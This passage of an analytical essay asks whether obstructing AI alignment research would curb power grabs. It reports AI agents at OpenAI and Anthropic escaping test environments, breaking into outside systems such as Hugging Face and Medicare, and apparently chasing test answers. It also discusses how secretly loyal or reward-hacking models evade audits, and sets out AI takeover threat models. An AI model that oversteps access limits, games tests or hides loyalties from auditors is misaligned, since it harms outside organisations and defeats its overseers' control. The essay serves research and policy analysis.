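If alignment failed, a plotter's AI might not cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* makes a similar point, that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. But an AI that hid its misalignment could help with the coup and then seize power for itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the report points out that the plotter would make this easier, because he would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check.

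So misalignment would probably deter someone plotting a coup only if alignment tests revealed it, as they did with OpenAI's shelved model. Without such tests, the plotter might go ahead, and the coup would succeed only until the AI took control of the country.

### Finding a hidden loyalty

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular person or group without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. They mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the model's developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to what the model knew about its own origins. Even if xAI is right, the case shows that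 a widely used product can favour someone without any announcement.

Researchers study detection by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so, and three of them found the hidden aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model for anyone to practise on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

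People who have played such a game can't play it again, because they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it many more targets. They chose 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to an open model through either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

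It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had a second model write many text fragments for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target might reveal things it had learned to hide in conversation. Tools for looking inside the models did less well than the best tools for questioning them.

One hidden behaviour was close to a secret loyalty. The model always praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model kept inventing users who said they worked for Anthropic. On models with the weaker training against confession, the investigator then found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

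The behaviour was hardest to find in models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. On these models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anyone planting a real loyalty would presumably try to make it at least as hard to find.

Repeating an audit may not help much, because the investigator failed far more often on some secrets than on others. In ordinary conversation, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17. Five audits would find the secret about 89% of the time if each had an independent 35.5% chance of success, but if the first audit misses a loyalty, the next four could easily miss it too.

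The investigator also had an easier job than a real auditor, because it knew that every model was hiding something and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A government inspector has to decide whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation could end a contract or a career. However, Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of the tools.

A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances is especially hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who couldn't see inside a model detected few such loyalties, though they did better when they knew whom the model served.

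So detection doesn't yet work well enough to rely on, and obstruction would keep it that way. Obstruction would also deprive a plotter of useful research. Forethought warns that a head of state could ask AI whether the army's systems were loyal enough to support a coup, and better audits would make the answer more accurate. He could also use studies of how models resist audits to hide a loyalty. But outsiders have little except the audit to go on, while someone who controls the training already has a good idea of what he put into the model.

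### AI that puts the law above its owner

Detecting disloyalty to the public is of little use if the AI is openly loyal to a ruler. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* describes a system that applies the law to itself as if it were a person, whether or not the person it works for wants it to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them any official power. A law-following robot would refuse a general's order to surround the parliament, as a conscientious soldier might.

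This research is almost useless to a plotter, but it is also a limited check on one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI system working as an engineer is trained to follow any legal instruction. Management rejects further ethical limits because they would reduce productivity, and the system then does things that are unethical but legal, possibly including planting secret loyalties in its successors. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised a similar problem, since a version of Claude that refused only illegal orders might well have done the surveillance Anthropic objected to.

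A ruler could also change the law first. Weimar Germany's parliament passed the Enabling Act in 1933, and an AI that obeyed every law would then have obeyed Hitler's laws. It might have been worse than a human official, who can deliberately lose a file or warn a neighbour. In a constitutional crisis, a law-following AI would have to decide which authority was right, and a ruler could use a clever AI adviser to give it a plausible legal argument for his side.

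These are reasons to do the research carefully and combine it with other safeguards. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) themselves call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

### Training a model to refuse

A developer can also train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power, whatever the law says. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants its models to have, in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's clause on power, under which Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

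This is about as close as a company has come to Friederich's idea of an AI that resists its own operators. It is also a direct product of alignment research, since a company has to be able to shape a model's values to give it this one. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always behave as the document intends. The model must also use a lot of judgment to decide what counts as "illegitimate", and someone plotting to seize power would describe the plan as an emergency measure.

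### Can a developer remove these limits?

Anthropic can retrain a model that refuses its requests, so the refusal may not bind the company. The constitution ranks support for legitimate human oversight above Claude's other priorities, so Claude shouldn't undermine the company's legitimate decisions to shut it down or train a replacement.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a post by the blogger thezvi, points out that the constitution doesn't specify who may change it or who must approve the changes. He thinks it will contain mistakes, so making it hard to amend now would be much too early. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for aligning a model, and not as something that binds Anthropic. An article in Lawfare likewise says the real power lies with the company that builds, configures and sells the model. *The technology of liberalism*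 predicts that an AI's values will be roughly what the laboratory's leaders want, except where customers or governments force them to make changes.

A plotter inside a company might not need to retrain a model. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have few safeguards, and Forethought notes that employees can use them. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, legitimately used a helpful-only Claude, which lacks the public version's safety training, to write the example conversations for their experiment. A chief executive could presumably get access too.

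Trained refusal can therefore stop a customer who has only the standard model, including a government department, or an employee who can't change the training. It is a much weaker barrier to the people at the top of the company, whom Forethought considers the most likely to plant a secret loyalty.

It could still slow plotters down. Changing a model requires access and, for now, help from other people, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. As AI takes over more of the development work, plotters will need fewer people and more cooperation from AI. Forethought therefore wants AI systems that do research to refuse to plant secret loyalties or get around security. It also recommends security measures that even senior executives can't bypass, and government oversight that a company can't switch off.

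Researchers could try to make a model's values much harder to overwrite. That would make it harder for anyone, including the developer, to retrain the model to serve a dictator, but it would also make mistakes in those values harder, perhaps impossible, to correct. This problem has no purely technical solution, because someone has to decide whose corrections the system accepts. For example, if two independent bodies had to approve any change, a plotter would have to win over both, and engineers could still fix faults.

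### What obstruction would take away

The two-probability model left out checks like these. Suppose that refusals and audits would stop the feared group from taking power in 30% of the cases in which it builds an aligned system. With q at 0.6 and a at 0.7, the group's chance of taking power is then 0.42 × 0.7, or about 0.29. If obstruction lowers a to 0.5 and also removes the checks, the chance is 0.30. Obstruction has then failed to reduce the group's chance of taking power and has raised the risk of misaligned AI by 20 percentage points.

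Obstruction reduces the group's chance of seizing power only if the checks would work less than about 29% of the time. If they would work 10% of the time, it reduces that chance from 0.38 to 0.30. Nobody has measured how often the checks would work, but against a determined chief executive it may well be less than 29% of the time today. The weaker the checks are, the more obstruction can reduce the group's chance, though it adds the same risk of misaligned AI.

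An obstructor could try to spare the research that supplies the checks. The table sets out what blocking each area would do.

| Research area | Effect on a would-be ruler | Effect on the checks | What obstruction weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI to follow instructions | Future systems carry out long plans less reliably, though current methods remain | Very little | The ruler |
| Shaping values with feedback or written principles | It is harder to give a model the ruler's politics | It is harder to teach a model to refuse him | Both |
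| Reading and steering a model's internal activity | Designers lose a precise way of changing its behaviour | Auditors lose a way of finding hidden aims | Both |
| Corrigibility | The ruler can't easily repurpose a system he takes over | Lawful overseers can't easily correct it either | Both |
| Robustness to hostile prompts | Citizens can get around his censorship more easily | Plotters can get around refusals more easily | Both |
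| Detecting hidden loyalties | He is less sure that his own AI is loyal | Auditors miss more loyalties | Mostly the checks |
| Law-following AI | Very little, unless he writes the laws | AI soldiers and officials are likelier to obey illegal orders | The checks |
| Refusing to help seize power | Very little | Customers and junior staff can get more help with a plot | The checks |

Obstruction has a clear benefit only when it targets research on instruction-following, but outsiders have the least chance of withholding that research because companies fund it themselves. Since the Pentagon dispute, companies have had less reason to pay for models that might refuse a powerful customer. A boycott by outsiders would therefore probably do the most damage to research on such refusals, which a would-be ruler has the most reason to fear.

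## Who is harmed by AI accidents, and do accidents shift power?

Many real systems fall somewhere between the two outcomes in the two-probability model, where a system either does what its builder wants or escapes everybody's control. In 2026 OpenAI's models did useful work for its customers while some of its agents broke into strangers' computers, and OpenAI still owned and ran them afterwards. If obstructing alignment research produced more systems like these, a feared group might keep its power while other people suffered the accidents.

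### Partly aligned systems

A partly aligned system may be too unreliable to serve a ruler. If a dictator's AI runs his secret police but ignores one order in five and invents evidence against loyal generals, he will probably go back to human officers. Someone who obstructs alignment research hopes for this outcome, but the dictator still has his prisons, and some people may end up in them because of the invented evidence.

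Another system might serve its owner well but still cause limited accidents. A company's AI purchasing agent could find good suppliers all year but once wipe a supplier's database while looking for a lower price. The supplier would lose its records. The company would still have an agent worth using, and would bear only the losses that a court or its customers could impose on it.

The most troubling AI system is one aligned well enough to be misused but not well enough to be safe. It might help a ruler close the courts and replace the army, then stop obeying him years later in a situation unlike anything in its training.

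A tyranny that ends in an AI takeover isn't necessarily worse than both complete success and complete failure, even if it sounds that way. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than tyranny might still prefer some years of tyranny to immediate extinction, and someone who thinks tyranny is worse might be relieved when it ended.

Misplaced trust can make an accident worse. Nobody would give an army to a system that failed every test, so its failure would probably only embarrass the ruler. But a system that had obeyed for years might already run the army, and the ruler might have removed the judges and journalists who could have raised the alarm. Brian Tomasik fears that nearly right goals could also make an accident worse, because an AI with such goals might treat people more cruelly than one with no interest in them.

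How often obstruction would produce such systems depends on whether AI becomes useful to a ruler before it becomes safe. Suppose alignment is scored from 0 to 100, and a ruler can use any system that scores at least 50, but a system is safe only if it scores at least 90. If research would have brought a system to 95 and obstruction leaves it at 70, the ruler can still use it and everybody is in more danger. To stop him from using it, obstruction would have to keep the score below 50.

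If an AI system were safe at an alignment score of 50 or above but couldn't run a conspiracy below 90, a score of 70 would be ideal, and obstructing alignment research might help. Events in 2026 suggest otherwise, at least for today's AI, because companies were selling capable models while still struggling to contain them.

In the model, lowering *a* from 0.7 to 0.5 cut the feared group's chance of control from 0.42 to 0.30. But the systems affected by obstruction would otherwise have been aligned, so many may be only slightly misaligned. If 15 of the 20 percentage points taken from *a* represent systems that obey their builder long enough to win power, the group's chance of taking power falls only to 0.39. The chance that the decisive system is unsafe still rises by 20 percentage points.

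### Would a small fault stay small?

An AI with a slightly wrong goal might cause a small accident or a takeover. The main reason to expect a takeover is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a very capable AI would have a reason to seek them.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power doesn't generally help with a goal more than moderate power does, and that trying to get it has drawbacks. For example, an AI writing a sales report might steal a password, but taking over the world wouldn't improve the report.

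Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that some goals, such as "maximize pleasure", have no natural limit, unlike "have fun tonight". They think there are strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals. A takeover might also take little effort for a system far superior to people.

They consider another objection, that an AGI might have no overall goal, only a collection of habits that different situations trigger. They expect such a system to learn to plan, since planning is so useful. Even if it didn't, some of its habits could be dangerous, because training keeps the habits that work. They call the argument for a takeover credible but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

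Small accidents can't provide that evidence, because an AI that steals a password and stops may have a limited goal or may be unable to do more.

### Tomasik's near misses

Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that getting alignment almost right could be worse than getting it completely wrong. An AI built to make as many paperclips as possible has no particular reason to create creatures that can suffer, but one that has nearly learned human values might create vast numbers of them, and a small mistake could make their lives terrible. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call such dangers suffering risks and argue that they deserve attention alongside extinction.

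Tomasik's simplest example is an AI that has a perfect description of human values but minimises them instead of maximising them, because an error reversed a plus sign. A more accurate description makes the result worse. He hopes this is unrealistic, but he points out that people make errors of the same kind. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas typing gibberish would have done no harm.

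In a slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects far less suffering here than in the reversed-sign case, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

He then considers how this risk changes with the amount of alignment research. With no research, AI wouldn't be directed towards human values at all, so a near miss couldn't happen. It also couldn't happen with perfect research, because AI would then have exactly those values. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research reduces it only if research has already passed that point.

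Someone who wants to obstruct alignment research could use this argument only if the peak is still ahead. Developers already train their models on human preferences, so obstruction can't take the world back to zero research. Obstruction might keep AI from reaching the peak, or keep it there for longer. Nobody knows where the peak is, so the curve is a poor guide to whether anyone should obstruct.

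Tomasik shows why a tiny risk could matter to someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering. If the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is possible, an AI that cares about preventing suffering can remove at most that millionth, but an AI with that goal reversed would create all the suffering possible. On this calculation, which he calls simplistic, the risk of a reversal outweighs the benefit of giving the AI that goal if the probability of a reversal is above one in a million.

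He doesn't conclude that people should do less alignment research. An AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony, while an AI built to make paperclips might simulate minds in pain if that helped it make more. Aligned AI could also create much happiness, which many people value. He has no firm view on which kind of AI would cause the most suffering, but he thinks research on avoiding near misses would do more good than changing the total amount of alignment research.

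His comparison with human rulers also counts against obstruction. He thinks basic instincts would stop most people from wanting as much suffering as possible, though he notes that many religious believers have approved of eternal torment. A nearly aligned AI might have no such instincts, so someone who fears a cruel ruler has some reason to fear that kind of AI even more.

### Who the accidents of 2026 harmed

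The accidents of 2026 were limited, and most of the known harm fell on organisations that had no part in building the AI.

Hugging Face discovered in July that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently related to tests of hacking skill.

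Hugging Face had to find and remove the intruder, investigate, and report the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

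The models had apparently gone looking for the answers to a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune reports. The break-in is therefore a good example of partial misalignment, because the models were pursuing a good test result, which was close to their task, in a way their makers didn't want. OpenAI accepts that their actions were misaligned with the goals of the task. But it was running them with reduced safeguards, so the case is weaker evidence about the models it sells.

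OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards and tightened its security. It could have done so earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

In June, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into private files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the files held general Medicare data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

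OpenAI didn't notice the Medicare breach until August, and in September it told the government through a public email address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor. The police hadn't opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics expects no penalty for OpenAI, but the Australian government had to investigate a breach it hadn't known about for months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails that show delays and worry among officials in Canberra.

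Anthropic caused similar harm. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks but still went public in November.

There may be many more victims. California's Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, and that the total doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. The Attorney General also mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a library of shared software. These claims have not yet been tested in court.

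According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI still kept control of its company and its models. Someone obstructing alignment research might hope for such accidents because they hurt the AI's developer, but the same agents could evidently hurt outsiders too.

### What governments gained

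Accidents could still shift power if they gave governments authority over developers. Several governments tried to get it.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes how Republican and Democratic senators separately demanded information. The senators could embarrass the company and learn more about what had happened, but their questions didn't change what it was allowed to do.

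On 29 September the White House and six technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, while the White House considered making the agreement binding. It is voluntary for now. President Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it mostly tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that the order places no obligations on private companies. But the firm thinks voluntary promises can, over time, shape what people expect of a responsible company, even one that never signed.

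Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with AI. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but by mid-October it was telling developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The companies made the accord a little more definite on 3 December, when they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Outsiders may learn more about the models as a result, but the companies choose the auditors, and no law punishes a company that misses a deadline.

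California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

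The state is also asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Eighty violations would come to at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A court could count many more, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fine. But the case had only just begun, and the state was already complaining that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and heavily edited documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

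California also depends on the industry it is suing. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it connected with Anthropic and OpenAI. This money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The report came too early to show how investors reacted to most of the investigations. OpenAI's later fundraising and Anthropic's stock market listing show that both companies could still attract money in November, but nobody knows whether they would have raised more without the accidents.

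Australia came closest to taking new authority because of an accident. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. It plans a regulator that can evaluate AI models independently and impose penalties that Information Age's *Australia plans AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes as significant. It may also criminalize a company's failure to prevent its AI from causing serious harm. But Parliament won't receive the bill until 2027, so as of December 2026 this authority was only planned. OpenAI and Anthropic had told Parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, which suggests that they don't regard that requirement as a serious loss of power.

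None of these measures put a government in charge of a developer's models. A regulator that can stop a dangerous test has power over a company, but it can't tell the company's AI to monitor journalists. The two powers aren't entirely separate, because a government that can shut a developer down can also demand favours in exchange for leaving it alone. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic show how that could work.

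Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the head of American intelligence leads the new task force. When a company reports that its AI agents broke into a database, it also tells the task force what those agents can do. People who fear OpenAI may welcome this supervision, but those who fear government surveillance may think the accidents have helped the group they fear.

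### Do small accidents lead to reform?

The Los Angeles Times notes that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". In discussions of AI, the phrase usually means an accident that causes wide alarm but little damage. Someone obstructing alignment research could argue that less of it would bring more warning shots, and that these would lead to laws restraining the group they fear.

The first part of this argument has some support. In Australia, a breach that the prime minister considered minor led the government to plan a regulator within months of learning about it. The White House accord also followed a summer of accidents, but company leaders were by then asking for a slower pace, so it is hard to say how much the accidents contributed.

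But the reforms deal mainly with containment, reporting and auditing. They would make it harder for a company's agents to break into other people's computers. Some audits might also uncover a hidden loyalty, but nothing in the published promises stops a company from using obedient AI to gain power. Reform after an accident is likely to address that kind of accident, while the obstructor is worried about who controls AI.

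Reform also requires someone to notice and understand the accident. OpenAI missed the Medicare breach for about two months. Under the accord, companies are supposed to monitor the alignment of their models, and obstructing alignment research would weaken the tests they need to do this.

The strongest objection to relying on small accidents is that nobody can choose their size. OpenAI didn't decide that its agents would open only five customer datasets. Similar agents with other credentials or another goal might have done far more damage.

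Even a small chance of disaster adds up over many accidents. If each accident had an independent 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 80 accidents would be about 55%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 8%. The first 80 losses of control at OpenAI evidently didn't include a catastrophe, which is somewhat reassuring, but even if the chance were 3.7% each, 80 accidents would pass without a catastrophe about one time in 20. Later accidents may also be more dangerous, because they will involve more capable models with access to more of the world's computers.

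The people who take this gamble also don't bear most of the harm. Hugging Face and Medicare didn't agree to serve as warnings, and the California Attorney General argues that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Someone who withheld research in the hope of a useful accident would impose the same kind of harm on the same people, with no more control over how severe it was.

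## When could it be rational to accept more accident risk?

Someone could accept that obstructing alignment research won't shift power to anyone they prefer and still choose to do it, because they would rather have no human control a superintelligence than have the wrong person control it. Andrew Sauer holds roughly this view. Evidence about markets and races can't refute it, since he isn't trying to help anyone win.

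### Sauer's argument

In his LessWrong post, Sauer accepts most of what alignment researchers believe. He thinks somebody will build AGI within a few decades and that it will probably kill everyone if misaligned. His objection is moral and has five steps.

1. A misaligned AI would kill people because it had no interest in them. Nobody would be left to suffer.
2. An AI aligned with somebody's values would take an interest in people and could keep them alive. At present a torturer's victims eventually die. Mind uploading, a hypothetical way to run a person's mind on a computer, would remove that limit and could create trillions of new victims.
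3. Nearly everyone has somebody whose suffering they want, excuse or ignore, so most people who might control the AI are the wrong people.
4. The AI would carry out its controllers' wishes and could fix their values in place for good.
5. Suffering on that scale is worse than extinction.

He concludes that people should oppose anything that makes AI more likely to share human values. He also considers whether a misaligned AI would create suffering minds because they were useful for its work. He replies that an aligned AI would then use them too, since most people don't even care about animals. But he doubts that such minds would be useful, because an AI in full control would want to get rid of any process that disliked its plans.

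The third step groups rulers who don't care about suffering with rulers who want it. A ruler who ignores the suffering of farm animals might let an AI build factory farms on other planets, but he would have no reason to object if it could make the same meat without animals. Only a ruler who wants his enemies to suffer would refuse a painless substitute.

### How common is extreme cruelty?

The commenter who answered Sauer in most detail thought he had exaggerated how many people want extreme suffering. People often call some suffering deserved, and societies have mistreated their underclasses, but that doesn't mean they support the worst torture anyone could devise. The commenter added that many people hate torture and work together to prevent it. The law usually forbids it, and the stigma against cruelty to children, prisoners and animals has grown over centuries. The cruellest acts today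 seem to be small-scale crimes by people without much power.

A later survey of 1,084 people, reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, gives Sauer some support. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents thought that humanity should build a hell, if there isn't one already, to torment the wicked endlessly. They also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. But agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, and some of them might hesitate if they could really build a hell.

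The worse a cruel future would be, the less likely it has to be for the argument to work. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a decent human future 1 and a lasting hell −H. If human control leads to hell with probability h and otherwise to a decent future, it is worse than extinction on average when H is above (1 − h)/h. That threshold is about 7 if h is 12%, and 999 if h is 0.1%. So Sauer could be wrong about most people and still have a case if he thinks hell is bad enough.

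The people who gain power may also be worse than average. David Althaus argues that malevolent people are common enough, and likely enough to gain and keep power, to influence the long-term future. But not every tyrant wants suffering for its own sake. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes fanatics and malevolent people from "pure conquerors", who would have no motive to torment anyone forever and might be open to compromise. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines sadism broadly enough to include wanting people to suffer because they deserve it, and still considers it very unlikely by default that anyone would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism.

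Obedient AI would also make it easier for a ruler to be kind. Another forum commenter points out that past rulers always had to worry about losing power, whereas someone with an obedient superintelligence could tell it to make people's lives better. A ruler would need only slightly more goodwill than malice. This view of dictators is optimistic, but it does show that the cruelty of past rulers isn't a direct measure of *h*.

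### Human takeover or AI takeover?

Davidson (2025) makes a less extreme case for preferring misaligned AI in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note. He starts by comparing the average AI with the average human, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, he argues, while developers train AI to be kind and honest and can watch it far more closely than society watches a person.

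But neither an average AI nor an average person would seize power. If an AI took over, its training must have failed somewhere. Davidson thinks the failure would mainly be in corrigibility, and that some of its good values might have survived. A person who took over would probably be self-obsessed and might be vengeful or sadistic, though a dictator with nothing left to fear would have fewer practical reasons to hurt people. Davidson also expects an AI ruler to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, unless the human took advice from AI.

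He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. The original January 2025 version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* went slightly further, saying he leaned towards "preferring AI". Both versions warn that developers will increasingly train AI on automatically scored tasks, which reward getting things done more than being good. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while looking for test answers fit that warning fairly well.

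Readers on LessWrong disputed several of these steps in replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because harder alignment makes an AI takeover more likely and the values of the AI that takes over worse. Another argued that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, since good behaviour earns the reward, so its kindness there would not be evidence of what it would do with power.

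The other main disagreement was about extinction. One reader argued that people's desires nearly always involve other people, so even a dictator who wants everyone to fear him has a reason to keep people alive. A second replied that a Hitler who could replace people with AI might kill more than 95% of them. The first still thought this was very different from extinction, because survivors might one day recover their freedom.

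Readers also disagreed about whether a dictator's cruelty would reach distant galaxies. One expected him to neglect galaxies he would never see, so people there might live quite well. Another pointed out that many people have ugly political beliefs about how everyone should live, and that a dictator bent on his own survival might send machines to use up those galaxies anyway.

Davidson's comparison doesn't support obstruction as directly as it may seem to. He compares two takeovers, but aligned AI may lead to neither. Alignment research also gives the AI he finds tolerable its decent values. Suppose rule by the feared group is worth −1, control by others 1, and takeover by a fairly decent AI 0.1. With q at 0.6, lowering *a* from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the expected value of the future from −0.11 to −0.05. But if the lost research also lowers the value of AI takeover to −0.1, the expected value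 instead falls to −0.15.

### What would misaligned AI do?

Sauer assumes that misaligned AI would kill everybody. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI at about 25%, and the expected death toll at about half of the people alive. An AI with no preference for keeping people alive would probably kill them as a by-product of its industrial growth. But sparing them would take well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use, so even a slight preference might be enough. People could still die in other ways, for example if an AI killed them to make its takeover easier.

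Redwood Research calls these notes low-effort and very speculative. A commenter who shared many of their intuitions gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little. The notes also say that survivors would lose their power over the future and might suffer something worse than death, for example if somebody used them as hostages to threaten another powerful being.

Doubt about extinction can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for obstruction. With q at 0.6 and misaligned AI valued at 0, obstruction was justified only if U(feared) was below −0.67. Suppose instead that extinction is 25% likely and survivors have a poor but bearable life worth 0.2. Misaligned AI is then worth 0.15, and the threshold rises to −0.42, which makes obstruction easier to justify. If the survivors' lives are worth −0.5, the threshold falls to −1.29, which makes obstruction harder to justify.

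For someone like Sauer, a small chance that misaligned AI creates a hell matters more than a large chance that people survive misaligned AI. If misaligned AI has a chance m of creating a hell and otherwise causes extinction, obstruction is rational only if h − m is above (1 − h)/H. If H is 1,000 and h is 1%, m must be below about 0.9%. The worse hell is, the more the choice depends only on whether people or misaligned AI would be more likely to create one.

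Nobody has a good estimate of either probability. Obstruction affects systems that would otherwise have been aligned, so the average misaligned AI is the wrong comparison. One of Davidson's readers noted that an AI that narrowly misses alignment is more likely to keep some human values. Those values might make it kinder, but they could also make it worse than an AI with no interest in people, as Tomasik's near misses show.

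### How the views set the break-even condition

The table shows when obstruction would be worthwhile under these views. The values are invented because none of the people discussed here gives any on this scale.

| View | Misaligned AI | Feared group | Others | Obstruction pays if q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all human rulers would create a hell, as Sauer fears | 0 | −100 | −10 | Anything |
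| Only the feared group would be extremely cruel | 0 | −10 | 1 | Above 9% |
| The feared group would seize power and be somewhat worse than a decent AI, as Davidson suspects | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | Above 78% |
| Misaligned AI would kill everyone, and even a dictator would leave people some hope | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Never high enough |

A person with the second view doesn't have to think the feared group is likely to win. But if misaligned AI had a 1% chance of creating a hell worth −100, its expected value would fall to −1, and q would have to be above 18%. The third view depends much more on the forecast, since people who merely prefer a decent AI to a dictator still have a lot to lose if somebody better would have controlled AI.

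### Does obstruction lower the chance enough?

Even someone who ranks the outcomes correctly has to show that obstruction makes the outcome they fear less likely. A general boycott of alignment research might not, because it would probably do the most damage to research on hidden loyalties and refusals, which helps prevent cruel people from controlling aligned AI.

Suppose AI has a 70% chance of being aligned, and aligned AI has a 2% chance of creating a hell. The total chance of hell is then 1.4%. If a boycott lowered the chance of alignment to 65% but raised the chance that aligned AI creates a hell to 3%, the total would be 1.95%. Sauer would have made both extinction and the result he fears more likely.

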